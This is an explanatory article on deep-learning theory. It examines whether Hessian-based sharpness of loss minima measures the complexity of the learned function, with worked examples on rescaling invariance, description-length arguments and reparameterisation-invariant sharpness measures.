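# Why Hessian-based sharpness does not measure the complexity of what a deep network has learned

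## Loss curvature and why it was taken to measure complexity

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and its weights are the numbers that determine that function. A large network has millions or billions of weights. Training adjusts them to lower the *training loss*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over the training examples. If we picture the training loss as a surface over all possible settings of the weights, called the *loss landscape*, training moves downhill on this surface and ends at or near a minimum.

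The *sharpness* of a minimum is how fast the loss rises around it as the weights change, and *flatness* is the opposite. Since the 1990s, many researchers have read flatness as a sign that the network has learned a simple function, which should therefore do well on new data. They usually measure it with the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The best-known objection comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), which showed that in many networks one can rescale the weights to make the sharpness arbitrarily large without changing the function. The case for flatness is still a serious one, and understanding it makes the objections easier to follow.

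### The Hessian and its summaries

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and outputs w times its input. If its only training example has input 3 and target 6, the squared-error loss is L(w) = (3w − 6)². The minimum is at w = 2, where the gradient (the slope of the loss) is zero and the second derivative is 18. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by ½ × 18 × 0.1² = 0.09. If the example had input 1 and target 2 instead, the minimum would still be at w = 2, but the second derivative would be 2 and the same move would raise the loss by only 0.01.

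With two weights, let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the training examples be the input (2, 2) with target 4 and the input (1, −1) with target 0. The average squared error is

L = ½ [(2w₁ + 2w₂ − 4)² + (w₁ − w₂)²],

and its minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 1. The gradient is now a pair of slopes, one per weight, and the Hessian is a 2 × 2 table with 5 in both diagonal places and 3 in both others. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures in its principal directions: 8 when both weights move together and 2 when they move in opposite directions. A step of length 0.1 from the minimum costs 0.04 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. In general, for a small change u in the weights, the loss rises by about ½uᵀHu. This is the *quadratic approximation*, and the Hessian H fixes it completely.

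The Hessian of the loss for a network with d weights has d eigenvalues. Ranking two minima by sharpness requires reducing each one's eigenvalues to a single number, and there are three common ways to do this.

- The largest eigenvalue (8 in the example) is the curvature in the steepest direction.
- The trace, the sum of the eigenvalues (10), governs the effect of random disturbance: independent noise of variance σ² on every weight raises the loss by ½σ² times the trace on average.
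- The determinant, the product of the eigenvalues (16), governs volume, as the derivation further on shows. People work with its logarithm, since a product over millions of eigenvalues overflows any computer's number format.

The full Hessian of a real network is impractical to write out, since a million weights would give it 10¹² entries. Its product with any chosen vector v is much easier to compute, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. In 1994, Barak Pearlmutter published an exact method for computing Hv that takes the same order of computation as a gradient. *Can Stability Be Detrimental?* (Wang and Roberts, 2024) uses this method to track the top eigenvectors through training.

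The largest eigenvalue and the trace can both be estimated from such products. Multiplying repeatedly by H turns almost any starting vector towards the direction of greatest curvature. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (5, 3) and then (34, 30), and the ratio of the two entries approaches 1. Lanczos iteration refines this by using all the intermediate vectors to build a small matrix whose largest eigenvalue converges quickly to that of H. Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by drawing vectors v with random entries of +1 and −1 and averaging vᵀHv. In the example, vᵀHv is 16 when the two signs agree and 4 when they differ, which gives an average of 10, the trace of H. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods on a Hessian that is first scaled by the sizes of the weights.

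The log-determinant is harder to estimate. It equals the trace of the matrix logarithm of H, so one can combine the two methods and use the small Lanczos matrix in place of H. But the Hessian of a deep network has many eigenvalues near zero, and their logarithms are large negative numbers. One therefore has to add a small constant to every eigenvalue first, and the result depends heavily on that constant.

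### What the curvature is made of

The weights affect the loss only through the network's outputs, so the chain rule splits the Hessian in two. Write f for the outputs on one example and ℓ for the loss on it as a function of those outputs. Let J hold the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and A the second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. Differentiating twice gives

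H = average over examples of [ JᵀAJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ ].

The first part is the *Gauss-Newton term*. The second, the *residual term*, multiplies the curvature of each output with respect to the weights by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. When the network fits an example exactly, the slope is zero, so the residual term for that example is also zero.

Wang and Roberts write out the smallest case in which the Hessian has both a Gauss-Newton part and a residual part. The output is a product of two weights, Θ = θ₁θ₂, and the loss is some function z(Θ). The Hessian has z″θ₂² and z″θ₁² on the diagonal and z″θ₁θ₂ + z′ off the diagonal. The terms containing z″ make up the Gauss-Newton part, with J = (θ₂, θ₁) and A = z″. The remaining z′ is the residual part, which is zero at the minimum.

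So when a network fits its training data, the curvature depends on how strongly the weights affect the outputs on the training inputs and how curved the loss is as a function of those outputs. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, the network can only approach an exact fit, so the residual term shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The formula includes only training inputs, which is some reason to doubt that it can measure the complexity of a function defined on all inputs.

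### What "complexity of the learned function" can mean

Complexity can mean at least three things. One is description length, the number of bits needed to specify the function. Another is roughness, which is how much and how often the output changes as the input changes. A third is the effective number of parameters, which is the number of independent directions in weight space that the data determine. If two weights affect a network's output only through their sum, the data can determine only the sum, so the two weights count as one effective parameter.

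A function's roughness does not determine how long its description must be. The function sin(1000x) is very rough but takes only ten characters to write, far fewer than a smooth curve with fifty arbitrary coefficients. The number of weights does not determine description length either. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) shows experimentally that deep networks can compress their training data even when the code includes the parameters.

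An older tradition instead measures the capacity of a whole class of functions. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) surveys two such measures. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way; for straight lines in the plane it is 3. Rademacher complexity is the ability of the class to fit random labels. Both are properties of the architecture, so they are the same for every function a given network might learn, and the paper reports that neither explains how well deep networks do on new data.

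That last phrase is where most of the confusion enters. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a network's performance on new data and on its training data. It is easy to measure, whereas the complexity of a learned function is not, so nearly all the experiments on flatness test it against the gap. The two do have a real connection. Fix a code for functions before seeing the data. If a learned function takes b bits in that code, then with probability at least 1 − δ over n random training examples, its error rate on new data exceeds its training error by at most

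√[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

For 10,000 bits, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 26 percentage points. But this is only an upper limit on the gap, so a function with a long description may still generalise well, for instance because the true relationship it has learned is itself complex. The gap also depends on factors other than the function, such as the amount of noise in the labels and which examples happened to be sampled.

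Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, define a "complexity measure" as a quantity that rises and falls with some aspect of generalisation. Under that definition, sharpness is a good complexity measure if it correlates with the generalisation gap, whether or not flat networks compute simple functions. Cheng and colleagues instead treat sharpness and complexity as separate factors that might each help explain the gap.

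### Why a wide minimum should need fewer bits

The argument that ties flatness to simplicity in the first sense, description length, goes back to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997). Suppose a sender wants to transmit a trained network. Its weights are real numbers, so sending them exactly would take infinitely many bits, but the sender can use any weights that make the network behave almost identically. At a flat minimum, many weights can change considerably with little effect on the loss, so the sender can round them more coarsely and use fewer digits than at a sharp minimum. The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, favours the model with the shorter code and predicts that it will generalise better.

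Hochreiter and Schmidhuber make the code explicit. Around the weight vector they place the largest box within which the network's outputs on the training inputs change by no more than a small tolerance. Each weight's permitted error, Δw, is half the length of the box's edge along that weight. To send a weight, the sender starts from the interval of values it could take, cuts it in half, writes 1 or 0 for the half that contains the weight, and repeats until the interval lies inside w ± Δw. For a weight of 0.3 that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Δw = 0.1 requires 3 halvings, ending at the interval from 0.25 to 0.375, and Δw = 0.01 requires 7. Up to an additive constant, the length of the message for all the weights is −Σ log₂ Δw, or minus the base-2 logarithm of the box's volume, so a bigger box gives a shorter message.

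They define flatness by how much the outputs change, and compute the box from the outputs' first derivatives, the J of the Gauss-Newton term. For squared error at an exact fit, this is nearly equivalent to using the Hessian of the loss, because A is then constant and only JᵀJ remains. In other cases the two can differ.

They also trained networks to minimise the error together with a penalty on message length. In one test, a network with 20 hidden units had to learn from 200 noisy points to tell whether the first of two coordinates was positive. The lowest error any method could achieve was 9.27%. Ten networks trained with the penalty ended 0.00 to 0.25 percentage points above that minimum, compared with 1.10 to 1.37 for ten ordinary networks. The penalised networks were also visibly simpler, using a single hidden unit connected to the one relevant coordinate. This is direct evidence about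 the learned function and does not rely on the generalisation gap. However, it comes from small networks trained with this explicit penalty, which is quite different from measuring the curvature of a network after ordinary training.

### From curvature to volume and evidence

The Hessian enters when one replaces the box by the full region of low loss. *Basin volume* is the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss lies within a tolerance ε of it. Under the quadratic approximation that region is the set of changes u with ½uᵀHu ≤ ε. Along the principal directions the condition reads Σλᵢuᵢ² ≤ 2ε, which describes an ellipsoid whose half-width in direction i is √(2ε/λᵢ). Multiplying the half-widths gives

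V(ε) = c_d · (2ε)^(d/2) · det(H)^(−1/2),

where c_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions (π when d = 2). The number of bits needed to point to the basin is then log₂(V₀/V), with V₀ the volume of all the weights one considered possible beforehand.

In the two-weight example the eigenvalues are 8 and 2. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and each weight could have been anywhere between −1 and 3, so that V₀ = 16. The half-widths are then 0.05 and 0.1, the area is 0.0157, and the basin fills about 1/1,019 of the square, so locating it takes 10.0 bits. A sharper minimum, with eigenvalues 128 and 32, has half-widths of 0.0125 and 0.025. Its area is sixteen times smaller, so locating it takes 14.0 bits. The difference of 4 bits is ½ log₂(4096/16), half the difference in log-determinant.

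Tightening the tolerance to 0.0025 would add 2 bits to both and leave the difference at 4. This holds in general: the approximation gives every minimum the same power of ε, namely d/2, so everything that distinguishes one minimum from another has to sit in the determinant. (It also requires every eigenvalue to be positive, because a single zero makes the formula's volume infinite.)

A Bayesian reaches the same term by another route. The *evidence* for a model is the probability it gives to the training labels, averaged over all weights according to a prior distribution p(w). If the loss L is the average negative log-probability of the correct labels, the n labels together have probability e^(−nL(w)), and the evidence is the integral of e^(−nL(w)) p(w) over w. Laplace's method replaces L by its quadratic approximation around a minimum w* and the prior by its value there. What remains is a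 Gaussian integral, equal to (2π/n)^(d/2) det(H)^(−1/2), so that

−log(evidence) ≈ nL(w*) − log p(w*) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det H.

The first term is the length of a message that gives the labels to someone who already has the network. The other terms together are the length of a message that describes the weights, at a precision that increases with n. Between two minima of the same architecture that fit equally well and are equally likely under the prior, only ½ log det H differs, and the two minima in the example again differ by 4 bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noted the connection to Bayesian inference, where a flat minimum is a "fat" maximum of the posterior, one that holds a lot of probability.

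The derivation is sound where its assumptions hold, but it counts the bits needed to describe the *weights*. Since the weights determine the function, this count is an upper bound on the function's description length in the chosen code. It is not a lower bound, because the same function may have a much shorter description that uses other weights or no weights at all. A sharp minimum therefore does not imply that the function is complex.

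### The experiments that made flatness popular

For about twenty years, few researchers worked on this. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) made it a mainstream interest, starting from a practical problem. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Larger batches make it easier to spread the work over many processors, but practitioners had found that the resulting networks did worse on test data.

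Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set, five times each, until the loss stopped improving. Computing Hessian eigenvalues was too expensive for them, so they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss they could find and recorded the rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the centre. For a small enough box this quantity tracks the largest eigenvalue. The averages, for the smallest and the largest network alike, pointed one way:

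| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (images) | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
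| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (images) | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Their explanation was that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow basins, so they settle only in wide ones. To explain why wide basins should generalise, they cited the description-length argument and, as alternatives, David MacKay's 1992 Bayesian work and a free-energy argument. None of their measurements provides evidence about the complexity of the functions themselves.

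The table is mixed evidence even about generalisation, because a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. The digit network became about 167 times sharper and lost 0.22 points of accuracy, while the deep CIFAR-100 network became 33 times sharper and lost 5.27. The paper's appendix also reports that, when the training data was enlarged with shifted, rotated and mirrored images, the large-batch version of the deep CIFAR-10 network still had a sharpness of 469 but reached 90.26% accuracy, against 89.82% for the small-batch version.

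Batch size affects more than sharpness. Keskar and colleagues found that the weights moved 3 to 10 times farther from their starting point in small-batch training than in large-batch training. Large batches also mean fewer updates for a fixed number of passes through the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), researchers found in later experiments that the generalization gap came from this shortage of updates, and they closed it completely by adjusting the number of updates.

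Jiang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of more than 40 measures. They varied seven training choices (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) with three settings each, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped training at the same cross-entropy, 0.01, so that no measure could score well just by reflecting differences in fit. Repeats and a second image dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks.

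Their first score is Kendall's rank correlation τ. It adds one for each pair of networks that the measure and the gap put in the same order, subtracts one for each pair they put in opposite orders, and divides the total by the number of pairs. The second, Ψ, computes τ only within groups of networks that differ in a single training choice, then averages over groups and choices, so a measure can't score well just by tracking one influential choice. A measure based only on network depth would get a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

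| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, perturbation scaled to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness combined with weight norm | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Path norm (from products of weights along each route from input to output) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Average-case sharpness, perturbation scaled to each weight's size | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Average-case sharpness combined with weight norm | 0.293 | 0.360 |
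| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound from the layers' spectral norms (how far each can stretch a vector) | −0.537 | −0.434 |

Sharpness measures performed best as a group, and people have cited the result in their favour ever since. A τ of 0.484 means that the best measure ordered about 74% of pairs correctly, where chance would give 50%. Its τ was high when depth (0.824) or learning rate (0.762) varied, but low when dropout did (0.148). Jiang and colleagues also tested how much information the measure adds about the ordering of gaps when up to two of the training choices are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.054 in the least favourable case, which was the highest of all the measures but still very low.

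The winning measure is how far one can push the weights, in proportion to their size, before training error reaches 10%. It is also not a Hessian quantity, since a push of that size can leave the region where second derivatives describe the loss. To test how much this matters, Cheng and colleagues compared pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower weight norm, and counted a sharpness measure as failing when that network had the larger gap. For a standard image network (ResNet-18) with its usual normalisation layers, the trace of their scaled Hessian failed in 3.5% of pairs and a version based on large perturbations in 3.0%, so the choice hardly mattered. Without the normalisation layers, large perturbations failed in 3.4% of pairs and the Hessian trace in 49.5%, which is close to chance.

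## Rescaling the weights changes the curvature but not the function

The argument for flat minima is based on the number of bits needed to describe one setting of the weights. Most deep networks can compute the same function with infinitely many settings, and the curvature can be a million times larger at one than at another. Dinh and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks, using the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

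### Why ReLU networks allow rescaling

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes relu(z) = max(z, 0), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying z by a positive number α doesn't change its sign, so relu(αz) = α·relu(z). If we multiply every weight in one layer by α, that layer's outputs are also multiplied by α. Dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels this change, so the network gives the same output on every input, including inputs outside the training data.

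Units usually add a constant, the bias, before applying the ReLU. We must then also multiply the first layer's biases by α and leave the next layer's biases unchanged. In a deeper network, each layer can have its own factor, as long as the factors multiply to 1.

In many networks, one can change the weights in more ways than this without changing the function. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* that one can rescale a single neuron by multiplying its incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α, so a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons allows 1,000 independent rescalings. In a linear network, which has no ReLUs, one can even multiply a layer by any invertible matrix and its neighbour by the inverse.

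### An example with two weights

Take the network f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x) with a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1. For positive w₁ the squared-error loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. These minima form a hyperbola, and at every one of them the network computes the same function, max(x, 0). Differentiating the loss twice and setting w₁w₂ = 1 gives

H = [[w₂², 1], [1, w₁²]].

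The determinant is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is always zero. Its eigenvector is tangent to the hyperbola, along which the loss does not change. The other eigenvalue therefore equals the trace, w₁² + w₂².

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Function | Trace and largest eigenvalue | Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | max(x, 0) | 2 | 0.005 |
| (10, 0.1) | max(x, 0) | 100.01 | 0.5 |
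| (100, 0.01) | max(x, 0) | 10,000.0001 | 50 |

The last column shows where the difference comes from. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output by 10% at (1, 1) but doubles it at (10, 0.1), where w₂ is only 0.1. The Hessian measures the effect of a step of fixed length, but how much that step changes the function depends on its size relative to the weight.

*On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) analyses the same landscape for a product of any number of weights. The Hessian at a minimum again has only one non-zero eigenvalue, proportional to the sum of 1/wᵢ², so it becomes very large when any weight is close to zero.

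The determinant is zero at all three points in the table, so it can't rank them. If we add the usual small constant, say 0.01, to each eigenvalue, the determinant becomes 0.0201 at (1, 1) and 1.0002 at (10, 0.1). Half the difference between their base-2 logarithms is 2.8, so under the volume argument the second network would get 2.8 more bits than the first, even though both compute the same function.

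### What Dinh and colleagues proved about the Hessian

In a network with one hidden layer, let θ₁ be the first-layer weights and θ₂ the second-layer weights. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged at every setting of the weights, so L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α). Differentiating both sides twice shows that, at the rescaled weights, second derivatives between two first-layer weights are divided by α², those between two second-layer weights are multiplied by α², and mixed ones stay the same. In the example, going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) means α = 10, so the diagonal entries of the Hessian change from 1 and 1 to 0.01 and 100.

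Rescaling can therefore make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, so unless the Hessian is zero, some weight has a positive second derivative γ. Suppose that weight is in the first layer. After rescaling, its second derivative is γ/α². The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it exceeds any chosen positive number M when α is smaller than √(γ/M). If the weight is in the second layer, we make α large instead. The trace also exceeds M, since at a minimum it is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue. A minimum that generalises well and has a nonzero Hessian can thus be made sharper than any given minimum that generalises badly, without changing its function.

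Rescaling can also make many directions steep at once, which matters because some definitions of a "wide valley" tolerate a few large eigenvalues. Dinh and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks of any depth without biases. If the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any value M at the same time. Suppose three layers have 5,000, 5,000 and 500 weights, and r is 2,000. Dividing the weights of both large layers by β and multiplying those of the small layer by β² leaves the function unchanged but multiplies every second derivative within the large layers by β². With β large enough, at least 1,500 of the 2,000 non-zero eigenvalues exceed M. The theorem guarantees nothing when r is no larger than m, as in the two-weight example, and biases can reduce the number of eigenvalues that rescaling can control.

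Rescaling also affects sharpness measures that don't use second derivatives. Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss within a fixed distance of the weights. If we rescale the weights so that the first layer's norm is within that distance, the search region includes a point where the first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The measured sharpness is then high, whatever function the network computes. Dinh and colleagues could not construct the same failure for a variant of the measure that searches only a random subspace.

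The problem also arises without ReLUs. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues prove in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) that the trace of the Hessian is unbounded whenever multiplying the weights by e^(λA) leaves the loss unchanged, for a fixed symmetric matrix A and every number λ. Rescaling is the case where A has 1 on the diagonal for each first-layer weight and −1 for each second-layer weight. The proof requires only that A times the Hessian is not zero.

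Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, but there is a limit to how flat it can make one. In the two-weight example, the trace never falls below 2. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) uses this asymmetry to defend flatness. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all its curvatures by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. The paper concludes that some sharp minima have no flat equivalent and that the distinction between sharp and flat minima still matters. This is right about rescaling whole layers, but rescaling single neurons can change the ratio between the curvatures of two weights in the same layer if the weights belong to different neurons.

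Rescaling the layers by moderate factors is enough to make sharpness a poor predictor of generalisation. Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with four initialisation schemes and four batch sizes, nine times each. They then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25, which changed neither the networks' functions nor their generalisation gaps. After the rescaling, the plain Hessian measures correlated only very weakly with the generalisation gap, while a version multiplied by the squared size of the layer's weights kept its correlation.

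### Why the low-loss region is infinite

Flatness can also be defined by the size of the low-loss region around a minimum instead of the curvature at a single point. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error. Dinh and colleagues formalize this region as all the weights that can be reached from a minimum along paths on which the loss stays less than ε above its value at the minimum. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this region has infinite volume around every minimum where neither layer is entirely zero, however small ε is, so its volume cannot distinguish flat minima from sharp ones.

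The proof starts with a small box around the minimum that lies inside the region. Rescaling every point of the box by α gives another box with the same losses, and a continuous path of rescalings connects the two. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, the new box has α^(n₁−n₂) times the volume of the old one. When n₁ and n₂ differ, we can choose α to make the new volume as large as we like. When they are equal, every copy has the same volume, but with a large enough α the copy does not overlap the original. Repeating this gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, all in one connected region.

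In the two-weight example with ε = 0.005, the region lies between the curves w₁w₂ = 0.9 and w₁w₂ = 1.1, so its width at a given w₁ is 0.2/w₁. The part between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 has area 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. The part between 10 and 100 has the same area, as does each further tenfold range, so the total area is infinite. Restricting the weights to a bounded range makes it finite. If that range includes both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the two points have the same area because they lie in the same region. The Hessian gives them different sharpness because it describes the region only near the point where it is computed.

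Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's code uses a finite box, but rescaling the weights can still change the message length. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 78,400 weights in the first layer and 1,000 in the second. Doubling the first-layer weights and halving the second-layer weights leaves the function unchanged, but it doubles the permitted error of each first-layer weight and halves that of each second-layer weight. If the range of possible values for each weight stays the same, the message becomes 77,400 bits shorter. The saving disappears if the sender instead stretches each range in proportion to the weights, so the message length depends on the range the sender assumed at the start.

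### Any smooth change of coordinates

Rescaling moves the network to a different point in the same weight space. In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) distinguish this from a change of coordinates, which changes only the numbers describing the network, like giving a length in centimetres instead of metres. A change of coordinates can alter the Hessian even more freely than rescaling can.

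Write the old weights as a smooth invertible function of new ones, w = g(u), and let J be the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to u (not the derivatives of the outputs, as before). Differentiating L(g(u)) twice with respect to u gives

H_new = JᵀHJ + Σₖ (∂L/∂wₖ) ∇²gₖ.

At a minimum of the loss, the slopes ∂L/∂wₖ are all zero, so H_new = JᵀHJ. Kristiadi and colleagues illustrate this with the loss Σwᵢ² and new weights u = 3w. Every eigenvalue falls from 2 to 2/9, and with ten weights the determinant falls from 1,024 to about 0.0000003.

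For any invertible J, the matrices H and JᵀHJ have the same number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. This is *Sylvester's law of inertia*, which James Joseph Sylvester published in 1852. Conversely, if two symmetric matrices agree in those three numbers, some invertible J turns one into the other. At a minimum, we can construct J by using the principal directions of H as the new axes and scaling the axis with eigenvalue λ by √(μ/λ), which changes that eigenvalue to μ. We can choose any positive μ separately for each positive eigenvalue.

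No eigenvalue's size can therefore belong to the function alone. Since a minimum has no negative eigenvalues, all that the law preserves is the rank of the Hessian, the number of directions with positive curvature. (Another quantity that survives every such change is the local learning coefficient, the exponent at which basin volume shrinks with the loss tolerance.)

A change of coordinates can alter which minima are flatter than others. Multiplying all the weights by 3 preserves their order, because it divides every curvature by 9. But Dinh and colleagues also construct changes that act only inside a small ball around one chosen minimum. If such a change stretches the inner part of the ball from radius 0.1 to radius 0.5 and squeezes the surrounding shell to make room, the curvature at that minimum falls by a factor of 25, while minima outside the ball keep theirs. Repeating this around other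 minima can put any finite number of them in any order by their largest Hessian eigenvalue.

The Bayesian argument for flatness survives a change of coordinates only if it includes both the prior density p(w*) and the determinant of the Hessian, which both appear in its formula for the evidence. The change multiplies the density by |det J| and the determinant by (det J)², so −log p(w*) falls by log |det J| and ½ log det H rises by the same amount. Their sum stays the same, but each term depends on the coordinates, so a comparison of determinants that leaves out the prior does too.

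Engineers routinely make such changes. Weight normalisation replaces a weight vector w by s·v/‖v‖ and trains the scale s and the vector v. Lengthening v leaves w unchanged but lowers the curvature with respect to v, and no other layer needs to compensate. Changing the length of v can therefore make the non-zero curvatures with respect to v as small or as large as desired. Kristiadi and colleagues rewrote a trained network with weight normalisation and recalculated the log evidence by the usual formula. The log evidence fell from −212.7 to −227.1, although the part that measures fit stayed at −143.4. Some of the drop arises because weight normalisation adds redundant weights.

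Nearly everyone measures sharpness in the ordinary weights, which removes the freedom to choose J. Rescaling can still change the sharpness, because it replaces one setting of those same weights with another.

Dinh and colleagues end with a similar warning about judging a function by how steeply its output changes with its input, a measure close to the roughness sense of complexity. This slope depends on how the input is represented. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, every slope becomes 255 times as large. This seems a milder problem than the one with weights, because a function has only one slope at each input once we fix the units, whereas the same function still has many different curvatures after we fix the coordinates of the weights.

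### The reply that training avoids such weights

The most common reply is that ordinary training doesn't end up at (100, 0.01), so it may not matter that such a point exists. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) takes this view, holding that sharpness is most relevant for the solutions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds.

Ordinary training probably avoids extreme rescalings. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps changes w₁² and w₂² at the same rate, so c = w₁² − w₂² stays constant. The same holds for the squared norms of whole layers in ReLU networks, so layers that start at similar sizes stay at similar sizes.

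But the same calculation shows that sharpness depends on the training procedure as well as on the function. When training reaches w₁w₂ = 1, the trace is √(c² + 4), so it ends at 2 if training starts from (0.1, 0.1) and at 9.2 if training starts from (3, 0.1), even though the function is the same. Other training choices matter too. Ginsburg shows that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks the difference c exponentially, and that the noise in SGD also reduces it when the steps have finite size.

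Xu and colleagues describe a case where training does settle on one value for the sharpness. They treat SGD as minimising the loss plus a small penalty on the average squared size of its mini-batch gradients. When a linear network learns a linear rule from noisy labels, every minimum selected in this way has the same Hessian eigenvalues, wherever training began. But those eigenvalues depend on the noise in the labels. For a two-layer network that learns to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, their formula gives a Hessian trace of 8 if both outputs have equally noisy labels, which is the lowest trace any minimum can have. The trace rises to 18.7 if the noise variance on one output is a hundredth of that on the other, and to 145.7 if it is a ten-thousandth, although the network computes the same function in all three cases. In their experiments, ReLU networks trained on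 handwritten digits also became sharper as the label noise became more uneven.

If we accept the reply, we can compare sharpness only between networks trained in the same way. Keskar and colleagues compared networks trained with different batch sizes, and so with different amounts of gradient noise. Some of the difference in sharpness they found could reflect which of several equivalent sets of weights training reached, but we can't tell how much from their measurements.

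The best support for the reply comes from work that looks at the learned function directly. In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on two-dimensional data, where the boundary between the predicted classes is visible and its straight segments can be counted. On a dataset with three classes, ordinary training gave a simple boundary and a Hessian with two eigenvalues clearly larger than the rest. Starting from weights that fitted random labels gave a much more complex boundary and more of these large eigenvalues. Starting from unusually large weights gave a slightly more complex boundary, which also took more eigenvectors to describe. Counting large eigenvalues instead of measuring their size makes the result less sensitive to rescaling, though not immune to it. However, the weights fitted to random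 labels were also unusually large, so in both comparisons the scale of the starting weights changed along with the function.

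## Sharpness measures designed to ignore reparameterisation

In the network f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x), the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but the trace of the Hessian is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second. Researchers have proposed several sharpness measures that give the same value at both. These measure the effect of a weight change relative to something that rescales along with the weights, such as the weights themselves, the other curvatures in the layer, or the resulting change in the network's predictions. Each removes some of the dependence on how the function is parameterised, but tests of whether they predict generalisation have had mixed results.

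### Scaling each change by the size of the weight

*Adaptive sharpness*, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets each weight change in proportion to its own size instead of by a fixed amount. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, describe two versions. The average-case version adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ| to each weight and takes the average rise in loss. The worst-case version takes the largest rise over all changes δ for which the vector of relative changes δᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ. At a minimum, and for small ρ, they are approximately

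average case: (ρ²/2) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

worst case: (ρ²/2) × the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|.

In the two-weight network, the diagonal entries of H are w₂² and w₁², so the sum is 2w₁²w₂², which is 2 at every minimum. The largest eigenvalue is also 2 at every minimum.

Suppose that multiplying the weights by some fixed positive factors never changes the function. The permitted changes to the weights scale by the same factors, so the network can reach exactly the same functions as before, and the largest and average rises in loss stay the same. This proof holds for any ρ and covers every such rescaling of layers and single neurons, as well as layers followed by a normalisation step that cancels the scale of their weights.

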